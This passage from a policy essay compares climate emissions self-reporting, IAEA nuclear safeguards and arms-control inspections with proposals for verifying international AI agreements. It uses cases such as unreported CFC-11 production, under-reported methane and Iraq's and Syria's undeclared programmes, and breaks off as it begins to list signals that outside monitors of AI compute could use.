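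The second round has begun. By 20 May 2026, 38 parties had filed this year's inventories, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). Nearly all were industrialised countries, most of which have compiled inventories every year for decades. Azerbaijan presented its second full report on 19 November at the UN climate conference in Antalya, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

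### Why defenders of the system accept its weaknesses

For many sources of greenhouse gas, national statistics give better estimates of emissions than inspections would. In a country with 30 million cars, an inspector who examined a thousand of them would learn how much each emits per kilometre, but not how far its owner drives. Fuel sales reflect the driving of almost all 30 million. A national total based on fuel sales will contain errors, but no feasible number of inspections would produce a better one.

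Defenders also point to the number of countries involved. At New START's rate of inspections, the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement would have to host almost 3,500 visits a year, whereas the UNFCCC managed 84 reviews in its first round. Many governments would refuse to let foreigners inspect their factories and farms. The Paris rules therefore call for reviews that are "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty. Defenders hope that governments with little to fear from a review will take part and report honestly, and that rough figures from large emitters such as China and India will be more useful than precise ones from a small emitter such as Denmark.

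The record only partly supports the idea that low intrusion encourages countries to participate. Far more countries report under the Paris Agreement than ever had limits under Kyoto, but the agreement requires less of them in other ways too, since each sets its own target. Low intrusion also did not stop the United States from leaving the agreement in January 2026.

Self-reporting with expert review can also help governments that want to report accurately but don't know their own emissions. An inspector cannot check a declaration if the ministry has no data to base it on. By June 2026, 91 developing countries had submitted a first report, and the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) summarises what they learned. More than 20 governments described better data collection, methods and quality checks. Some had set up central databases,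 and one planned to use its review to rely less on flexibility.

These are the governments' own accounts, and the same document contains less encouraging ones. Many countries depended on foreign consultants to compile their inventories, or on a few trained officials who might leave. Funding often came from separate short-term projects. Such a country may have to start again for each report. Transparency Partnership's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides, adds that reviews turn up many small inconsistencies, some of which a country can't resolve because it lacks the data or resources. It recommends putting them in a plan for later improvement.

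The argument most relevant to cheating is that the UNFCCC publishes the reports, so outsiders can check them. Suppose a country reports that it burned 100 million tonnes of coal and that each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A scientist anywhere can look up both figures. If she has measured the coal and found that it releases 2.2 tonnes per tonne, she can recalculate the emissions as 220 million tonnes instead of 200 million. She doesn't need an invitation from the government or permission from the reviewers, and researchers have exposed some large errors with independent measurements. Only the US and Russian governments could see the full New START database, so outsiders had no comparable way to check it.

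Many rich countries make broader claims, telling the UNFCCC (2025) that the framework encourages more ambitious climate policy and strengthens accountability. It is too early to test the claim about ambition after one round of reports, because a government that cut its emissions may have had other reasons.

### AI companies report on themselves

AI governance has so far relied mostly on reporting. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework based on the code since February 2025. Twenty organisations in seven countries reported in the first year, according to *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a post by outside contributors on the OECD's AI policy site.

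Organisations using the framework answer questions about how they identify risks, test their systems, reduce the dangers they find and deal with incidents. The questions also cover monitoring, accountability and ways to label AI-generated content. Because they are about practices, the answers are mostly descriptions. There is no equivalent of activity data or an emission factor, so there is no total to recalculate.

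The OECD analysed the first twenty reports and concluded that such disclosures can give policymakers a shared body of evidence. But it describes no stage at which specialists question a company about its answers, as climate reviewers question a government. If a developer claims to test its models thoroughly before release, readers have to decide whether to believe it.

The contributors, who write partly from an industry perspective, defend voluntary reporting because it can change as quickly as the technology does. They think a standard set of questions makes companies' practices comparable, gives governments material for later rules, and turns general principles into tasks that someone at the company has to do. This last point resembles the capacity argument for climate reports. They would also extend the framework to chip makers and companies that supply computing power, and add questions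 about agents and model security.

Their precedents are less convincing. They compare the reports to the risk disclosures of large banks, but the law generally requires those disclosures, and supervisors can examine the banks' books. They also cite the bodies that coordinate the internet through voluntary standards, but a network that ignores those standards can't exchange data with the others, so it has an immediate reason to follow them. An AI company that exaggerates its safety testing in a voluntary report faces no such immediate consequence.

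The United States took a similar approach on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories state that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it had a "tremendous self-policing aspect".

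In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies, criticises the accord's wording. The committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. In Greene's terms, the accord lacks assessability. The official still sees promising ideas in it, and in one place the companies do say they "will" meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

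Some governments have gone beyond voluntary reports. The European Union requires developers to notify it of models above its compute threshold, and newer laws require companies to report serious incidents. Triolo's and Yuyuan Tantian's proposals for the US–Chinese incident channel also start with company reports, since a government can't pass on what its own companies haven't told it.

Climate reporting offers some support for starting this way, because its rules became stricter over time. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and the IPCC issued its first inventory guidelines in the mid-1990s. But common reporting rules for rich and poor countries did not take full effect until the reports due at the end of 2024, more than thirty years after the convention.

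## The case for declarations that outsiders check

Self-reports and inspections can also work together. Under New START, Russian officials declared every Russian missile in a database before American inspectors checked any of them. Similarly, any scientist who has measured the coal can check a published climate report. Supporters of a third view therefore treat the two models as ends of a range. Every arrangement in that range requires a party to declare something, but arrangements differ in how much of the declaration outsiders check and whether they also look for things it leaves out.

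The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works near the middle of this range. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the agency check their civilian nuclear programmes. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports the totals, much as an environment ministry does with emissions, but inspectors also come and measure some of the material themselves. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put these checks, known as *safeguards*, at about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, whereas New START allowed 36 inspections a year.

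### Accounting for plutonium

A nuclear plant has to count and measure all its nuclear material and send the IAEA an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the agency feeds this list into a *material balance*, a calculation meant to reveal losses or theft:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

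Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships out 290 kg and measures 506 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 300 − 290 − 506 = 4 kg. Somebody may have taken the 4 kg, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly off. The figure is hardly ever zero, so the IAEA has to judge whether it is larger than normal error would explain. A plant could hide a theft by writing down a closing stock of 510 kg, so inspectors also weigh and analyse items they choose themselves.

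How serious it is for material to go missing depends on how much it takes to make a bomb. The IAEA uses a measure called a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

Inspectors can avoid measuring everything again on each visit by putting a seal on each container they have checked. Nobody can remove the seal without leaving a trace, and cameras record what happens in storage halls between visits. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*.

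The balance works well for small stocks and badly for large flows. A big reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements have an error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities. Somebody could remove enough plutonium for a bomb, and the missing 8 kg would be only a tenth of the normal uncertainty. The plant would have to cut its error to 0.1 per cent to bring the uncertainty down to a single significant quantity.

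The plant could also draw up the balance every month. About 670 kg passes through in that time, so the uncertainty from the flow is under 7 kg, and inspectors could more easily notice the sudden loss of a whole significant quantity. But a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would still have 8 kg within a year. The plant would also have to halt production every month to measure what was in its tanks and pipes, or estimate it. At such plants, inspectors therefore need cameras, seals and their own instruments as well as the accounts.

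The accuracy an inventory needs depends on how much damage someone could do with the amount that could go undetected within its margin of error. An error of 1 per cent would be excellent in a greenhouse-gas inventory. A government can tolerate an uncertainty of 11 per cent in its emissions from coal because no single tonne of carbon dioxide does much harm.

### Looking for what nobody declared

A material balance covers only declared material, however precise the scales. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on nuclear weapons while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency had been testing the correctness of Iraq's declarations but had few means of testing their completeness.

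Its answer, in 1997, was the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. Countries that sign must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for *centrifuges*, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours. They can also take *environmental samples* by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles behind, and a laboratory can tell from them how highly the uranium was enriched. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these samples, material accounts, inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images as the main elements of IAEA verification.

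The agency also reads what others publish. Krawec describes a database that automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts confirm or discard each entry, then compare the confirmed ones with the country's declarations and the inspectors' findings. Countries can also volunteer information, such as details of their trade in uranium ore. If one country reports selling ore to another that doesn't report buying it, the agency has a reason to ask questions.

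Krawec attributes the strength of safeguards to this cross-checking. A government that diverts material has to falsify its accounts, deceive the inspectors and keep its suppliers' paperwork consistent with the false accounts. The agency also has data that did not come from the country's officials.

The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only voluntarily and only at civilian sites. Safeguards therefore apply in full only to countries that gave up the weapons. An AI agreement would have to apply in full to the United States and China, because they lead the field.

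### What the IAEA can't confirm in Iran

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the campaign. Seventeen months later, the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

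The agency has also lost track of material that Iran declared long before. Inspectors used to be in Iranian facilities almost every day, but now they cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The highly enriched uranium, at up to 60 per cent uranium-235, contains about ten significant quantities, which the IAEA sets at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. Measurement error caused an uncertainty of the same size at the plutonium plant, whereas the cause in Iran is a lack of access.

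Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote in November 2026 that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This is not an accusation, and the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of his report, stressed that it doesn't prove Iran has used the uranium for weapons.

By November 2025 Iran had let inspectors back into many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, according to the IAEA (2025). That September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister had agreed on procedures for inspecting all the declared sites, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. A year later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

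The Iranian government argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack Iran. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government that fears an attack has a reason not to tell outsiders where its facilities are.

Thanks to years of declarations and inspections, the IAEA can state to a tenth of a kilogram how much highly enriched uranium it has lost track of. But if inspectors returned and found 430 kg, they would still have to work out whether the bombs had scattered the other 11 kg or someone had removed it.

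A gap in monitoring would be worse for AI than for uranium, because inspectors can still weigh uranium afterwards but couldn't reconstruct a month of missing computing records from the chips.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA came to divide nuclear verification after Iraq. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and rule out undeclared uses. The table shows the paper's further breakdown of both tasks and adds the nearest equivalent in nuclear safeguards.

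| What verifiers have to establish | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|
| The declared training produced the declared model | Inspectors measure a sample of the declared material |
| The model, data and code have the properties the rules require | None |
| Declarations account for all the work done in known data centres | Material balance |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips | Search for undeclared activity under the Additional Protocol |

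A company that owns 20,000 chips might declare that it used 5,000 of them for two months to train a model, and that the model failed to break into a simulated network. Verifiers would want evidence that this run produced this model and that the test result is genuine. They would also have to find out what the other 15,000 chips were doing, and whether the company has another building it hasn't mentioned.

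Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these tasks, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistle-blower programmes, so that verifiers could still catch a violation if one layer failed. Their proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They also point out that a government could prove it kept to a limit on training compute without anyone knowing whether the limit made AI safer.

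*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a system in which companies declare how they use computing power and outsiders check those declarations. Companies would announce large training runs in advance, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. To test the reports, auditors might send a computational puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that returns its solution too late may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would later visit to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips and whether the reports were accurate.

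In Belfield's plan, an international agency would monitor the national regulators, and only countries it approved could import the most advanced chips. Unlike the Paris Agreement, this would give governments a reason to accept inspections. But the incentive would be weaker for a country that can make good chips itself.

Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify many agreements on AI, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They think this is possible within a few years for work in data centres. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in ordinary data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Computers there could analyse one side's secret records and show the other side only whether the first had kept the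 rules. The researchers are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

Krawec assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, asking whether each has a counterpart in AI and how feasible it would be. She discusses three in detail:

- A public database of open information about AI models and hardware scored high, because independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or company.
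- Voluntary declarations by AI companies, for example about computing use or outside audits, scored in the middle. Companies already publish *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, but they can stop whenever they like.
- Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre scored low, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them.

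The results suggest that the IAEA's approach would be hard to copy quickly, because the itemised list, which is the basis of the material balance, is the least feasible of the three. A public database would be useful, but it would contain mostly what companies and governments had chosen to reveal, along with leaks. Krawec expects its coverage to be incomplete.

In a study for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and his co-authors analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties carried out their own inspections 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones did.

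One proposal is a global monitoring network for AI that would combine electricity data, chip exports, cloud usage patterns and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked. An unusual pattern would trigger some inspections automatically, because countries have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally.

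The treaty data only partly support this design. They show what negotiators chose, not necessarily what worked best, and even among treaties with many members, slightly fewer than half used international inspectors. An automatic trigger also wouldn't get inspectors into a site. The IAEA already knows which Iranian sites it wants to visit but still lacks the access it needs.

The latest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), was published on 24 November 2026 by a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers. It starts from the need to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", which is what Greene calls assessability. It then describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The other proposals contain tools that seem to fit each label: audits are a form of oversight, a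 cryptographic record of a chip's work is a kind of proof, and Harack and colleagues' verification hardware is infrastructure.

### Where the proposals disagree

These researchers all want outsiders to test declarations, but they disagree about how soon outsiders could do so. Harack and colleagues don't think this depends on speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could get around the chip-based and device-based layers, and note that many of the tools don't exist yet. These two groups differ partly in emphasis, since Miles Brundage is an author of both reports and Harack's group also foresees major investment. Shih and colleagues, the most reserved, say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

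They also differ on what should come first. The Uppsala group would put continuous monitoring first and keep inspections in reserve. Krawec would start with open information. Baker and colleagues think that whistle-blower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need the least preparation. Scher and colleagues would start with physical access to the chips.

Proposals also differ on who should do the checking. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which would grow out of cooperation between government AI safety institutes. The Uppsala group would rather create a new organisation than give the job to the IAEA. Its model is the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, which has more experience of working with industry. The group expects staffing to be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior engineer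 at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence services among their six layers, but another country would find it hard to confirm what those services report.

Hidden data centres remain a weak point for all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, uses an estimate that monitors could detect an undeclared site with the power of 10,000 H100s, but acknowledges that this rests on a single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study. Nobody has established whether monitors would find a site half that size, which would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days running at half its chips' peak speed.

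War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* raises an objection to the whole approach. Its test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance. Closer monitoring gives each side more assurance but may also reveal valuable secrets. If the two governments restrict monitoring to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusion. Harack and colleagues' trusted data centre is meant to solve this problem, but nobody has yet built one that both governments accept.

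Supporters of counting, of self-reporting and of a mixture disagree on four questions. The first is how reliable self-reports are. If governments and companies mostly make honest mistakes, expert review may be enough, but if they lie when the stakes are high, someone has to check at the source. The second is what outsiders can count, because a count of chips is of little use if many of them are in unknown locations. The third is what outsiders can measure, since inspectors can't tell from a chip's serial number how much training took place or what a model can do. The fourth is what the parties will accept. Iran's uranium could be counted and measured, and the IAEA had the legal right to inspect it, but inspectors still can't get access.

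## How far have self-reports been wrong, and what exposed the errors?

Past checks give some indication of how far self-reports can be trusted. Scientists have compared governments' figures for several gases with measurements of the air, and inspectors have compared weapons declarations with what they found. Some declarations were accurate to within a few per cent, while others left out whole factories.

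### CFC-11 that nobody admitted making

The Montreal Protocol required governments to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but without new production the leaks should have shrunk every year.

Instead, emissions rose, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They worked from air samples taken at remote stations. CFC-11 lasts about 57 years in the atmosphere on average, so roughly one fifty-seventh of it breaks down each year. In 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes, of which some 92,000 tonnes would break down within a year. But the total was falling by only about 24,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have made up the difference:

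92,000 − 24,000 = 68,000 tonnes a year

These are round numbers. The researchers' own model gives 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 between 2002 and 2012.

The calculation depends on how fast the gas breaks down and how air moves between layers of the atmosphere, and both can change with the winds. After running more detailed simulations, the researchers concluded that such changes might explain up to half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn peaks in CFC-11 had begun to coincide with peaks in other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak at twice the rate of fifteen years earlier, so the likely explanation was new, unreported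 production.

Air samples from Hawaii could not show which companies were responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, looked for them in China. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) drew on evidence from eighteen companies in ten provinces and concluded that the foam industry's use of CFC-11 was "widespread and pervasive".

The Chinese government then investigated 19 foam companies. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* quotes the results from a letter by the Chinese embassy in London. Officials detected CFC-11 at one company, found none at twelve and were still investigating the other six. They also uncovered two businesses making the gas. The twelve clean results are hard to interpret because the companies had reason to expect a visit once newspapers had reported the story.

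Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) meanwhile narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from two stations closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of the Chinese mainland. They compared peaks in the measurements with weather models that simulate how pollution travels, and traced the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

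This accounts for about 60 per cent of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The rest of the increase is hard to trace because few parts of the world have stations close enough downwind.

Global CFC-11 emissions began rising in 2013, the increase became public in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. Chipperfield's team put the excess at between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes, enough to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by roughly a year. Publication probably contributed to the fall, but eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had already dropped in about 2016 and 2017, so production may have been shrinking before the scientists published.

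The evidence suggests that companies broke Chinese law, and the police filed charges against the two producers. The evidence does not show that officials knew of the production and left it out of their reports, since a ministry can submit a false declaration in good faith if someone has deceived it.

Air measurements can also support a government's account. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the country had phased out CFC-12, a related gas.

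### Methane that escapes between the wells

A ministry can estimate methane emissions from an oilfield by multiplying the number of wells by an average leak. This can give the wrong total because a few sites emit most of the methane. The International Energy Agency cites a study of small American wells in which researchers detected no methane at more than half of the sites, while the top tenth of sources emitted about 90 per cent of the methane.

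Suppose an oilfield has 1,000 wells, of which 990 leak 1 tonne a year and ten leak 500 tonnes. The true total is 5,990 tonnes a year. If an official measures 20 wells at random, she has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all ten big leaks. If she misses them, she will estimate the average leak at 1 tonne and the total at 1,000 tonnes, about a sixth of the real figure, even though her arithmetic is correct.

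Aircraft and satellites can survey the whole field. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so an instrument overhead can measure how much of the gas is below it from the sunlight reflected off the ground. That measurement and the wind speed are used to calculate the emission rate in tonnes per hour. Evan Sherwin and colleagues analysed about a million aerial measurements of American oil and gas sites, and in 2024 reported roughly three times as much methane as the government's inventory implied.

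The IEA's 2025 *Global Methane Tracker*, quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*, estimated that the energy industry worldwide emits about 80 per cent more methane than countries report to the UNFCCC. The gap was narrowest in Europe, where governments submit inventories regularly and some companies measure their emissions. The differences are smaller for all human-caused methane, which includes emissions from cattle and rice. Climate TRACE, a coalition that compiles its own emissions estimates, lists 326 million tonnes from the UNFCCC data, 345 million from the IEA and an upper bound of 392 million from a study that used satellite data.

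These comparisons check self-reports against figures that are also partly calculated. IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) puts methane emissions from fossil fuels at 124 million tonnes a year, using leak rates from similar places where measurements are lacking. The agency rates the available data as "moderate" for only one of the ten largest emitters, the United States. For six others the data are "limited", and for Russia, Venezuela and Indonesia there are none. Snow and ice make leaks hard to see from orbit in much of Russia, as do clouds in Venezuela.

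Outside estimates sometimes differ more from each other than from the government's figure. China officially reports 21 million tonnes of methane from coal mines. The IEA estimates 22 million and a mine-by-mine calculation gives 21.4 million, but a satellite-based study found about 14 million. If the satellite study is right, China's official figure is about 50% too high.

Satellite data has exposed other, clearer gaps. On the west coast of Turkmenistan, satellite-detected activity by "super-emitters", the largest leaks, grew by 8 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, and IEA analysts note that current inventories don't capture the trend. In Colombia, researchers found under-reporting in the energy sector by combining satellite readings with the national inventory. The IEA sees this method as a way for other countries to improve their own figures.

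Much of this may be honest error. Researchers who measured gas cookers in Latin America found emissions six to nineteen times higher than the IPCC's default factors imply. A ministry that followed the guidelines would therefore report far too low a figure for emissions from these cookers, and an expert reviewer using the same guidelines would find nothing wrong.

### Six hundred million tonnes of coal

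In 2015 China raised its figure for the coal it had used in 2012 from about 3.5 billion tonnes to about 4.1 billion, an increase of 17 per cent. The difference was almost three-quarters of what the United States used in 2012. China's own National Bureau of Statistics found the error through a 2013 economic census, which covered small companies that its regular surveys had missed. It revised the figures back to 2000, so some of the errors had stood for more than a decade. The change appeared in a statistical yearbook and attracted little notice abroad until The New York Times reported it in November 2015.

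Two earlier studies had pointed to errors in China's energy statistics. In 2006 Hajime Akimoto and colleagues compared the national figures with satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas produced by burning fuel. The figures showed coal use falling in the late 1990s, but the satellite readings showed no matching fall in pollution. In 2012 Dabo Guan and colleagues added up the provinces' energy statistics and found that they implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 than the national statistics did.

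The causes were probably mixed. A statistical office that has to track thousands of small mines and boilers will miss some. But some small mines had also kept operating after the government ordered them to close, and neither their owners nor local officials wanted to report the output.

The emission factor was also wrong, but in the opposite direction. Zhu Liu and colleagues analysed coal from Chinese mines and reported in 2015 that its emission factor was about 40 per cent lower than the IPCC's default. If they are right, correcting the tonnage but keeping the default factor would have made the emissions estimate less accurate.

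### Carbon dioxide from fuel, where the inventories hold up

In countries with good energy statistics, the figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are usually accurate to within about 5 per cent. Companies trade the fuel and governments tax it, so several parties record the same fuel, and some of them lose money if the records are wrong. Almost all the carbon in the fuel turns into carbon dioxide when it burns, whether the engine is old or new. Methane leaks are harder to estimate because nobody buys or sells the leaked gas, and the amount depends on the condition of the valves.

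Atmospheric measurements are less useful for checking reported carbon dioxide emissions than for CFC-11, because plants and soils absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than people do. Scientists can distinguish fossil carbon dioxide from that released by plants and soils by measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon present in living plants but not in coal or oil, where it decayed long ago. Fossil carbon dioxide therefore lowers the share of carbon-14 in an air sample. When Sourish Basu and colleagues used this method to estimate American emissions for 2010, their result was within about 10 per cent of the official inventory. The method would expose a grossly false inventory but could not settle a dispute over 3 per cent.

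### Iraq, Syria and the buildings nobody listed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year, mostly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. They correctly found that all of it was there. But in other buildings at the same centre, Iraqi scientists had been working for most of a decade on enriching uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared them.

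After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, did not mention its uranium enrichment programme. But American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha, and an Iraqi defector described the enrichment equipment. In June, with the help of American intelligence, inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying some of this equipment out of a military base. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors had photographed the load. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

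Even then the account was incomplete. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. If the war had not interrupted the work, the inspectors' figures for the declared material might have become wrong too.

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty, verified their destruction. As far as anyone knows, the declared chemicals are gone.

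The OPCW soon doubted that Syria had declared everything it had. In 2014 it set up a team to examine the declaration. Samples from declared sites contained traces of nerve agents and related chemicals that Syria had not reported. The government amended its declaration repeatedly, often after the team confronted it with a laboratory result. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By December 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

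The inspectors could look further only after more than eleven years and a change of government. In the spring of 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, whereas Assad's government had declared fewer than thirty. Inspectors have since visited declared and undeclared sites, taken samples, interviewed people who worked on the programme and collected thousands of documents. Some of the suspected sites may turn out to have had no connection with the programme.

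In both countries, inspectors at declared sites missed the places that mattered. But in Syria, traces they found at the declared sites first showed that the declaration was incomplete, although they did not show where the rest was.

### Which checks catch which errors

The cases involve three kinds of failure. An honest error is a mistake by someone who had the means to do better or followed a faulty method, as with the gas cookers. Weak capacity means the government cannot collect the data, as with many of China's small coal users. Deception means a government or company knows the truth and hides it, as Iraq and the CFC-11 producers did. The table shows what each check can do about these failures.

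| Check | Honest error | Weak capacity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Finds departures from the agreed method, but not faults in the method | Finds gaps in the data | Rarely finds false figures that are consistent |
| Comparing separate statistics | Finds many errors | Finds some missing activity | Works if the deceiver left one set unaltered |
| Visits to declared sites | Find wrong counts | Find poor records | Find missing items, but not hidden sites |
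| Air samples and satellite readings | Show roughly how large the error is | Fill some gaps | Reveal hidden releases, but seldom who is responsible |
| Defectors, investigators and documents | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Can reveal hidden sites and intentions |

In most of these cases, outsiders learned of a serious error because a physical trace had escaped the declarer's control. CFC-11 drifted to Hawaii, uranium stuck to the hostages' clothes, and nerve-agent residue remained in Syrian equipment. People with inside knowledge usually then supplied details that outsiders could not learn from the trace, such as the name of a company or the address of a building.

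The Chinese coal revision doesn't fit this pattern well, because a government census found the missing tonnes, though satellite data had already suggested a problem. Good inventories also don't always need a physical check. The figures for carbon dioxide from fuel were reliable long before anyone tested them with carbon-14. Both cases, like the others, had a second source of information that whoever made the error did not control. For fuel, that source is the records of buyers, sellers and tax offices.

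Independent evidence can also mislead. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it no longer had any weapons of mass destruction. The American and British governments did not believe it, citing satellite photographs, intercepted aluminium tubes and a defector's story about mobile laboratories. After the invasion, American investigators searched the country for well over a year and found no stockpiles. Iraq's declaration had been true on the main point. Inspectors in Iraq before the war had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, so in that case visits were a better guide than evidence collected from a distance.

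The list of exposed errors is also a biased sample, because nobody hears of an error that leaves no trace. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, noted that countries appear to comply with almost all their environmental commitments, although hardly anyone checks the data they submit closely. He thought the main reason was that governments promise little beyond what they already do. If so, a clean record under an easy treaty is poor evidence of how the same governments would report under a demanding one. The cases therefore show that physical signals have exposed errors that reviewers and routine inspectors missed, but they can't show how many errors remain undiscovered.

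### What could play the part of the atmosphere for AI

Air is useful to monitors because a factory cannot stop its gas from mixing into it, and because the concentration rises with the tonnes released. Any laboratory with the right instrument can take a sample without asking the country responsible. Nobody breathes out floating-point operations, so monitors of AI would have to look for other signals that reach outsiders without a developer's cooperation. There are several candidates:

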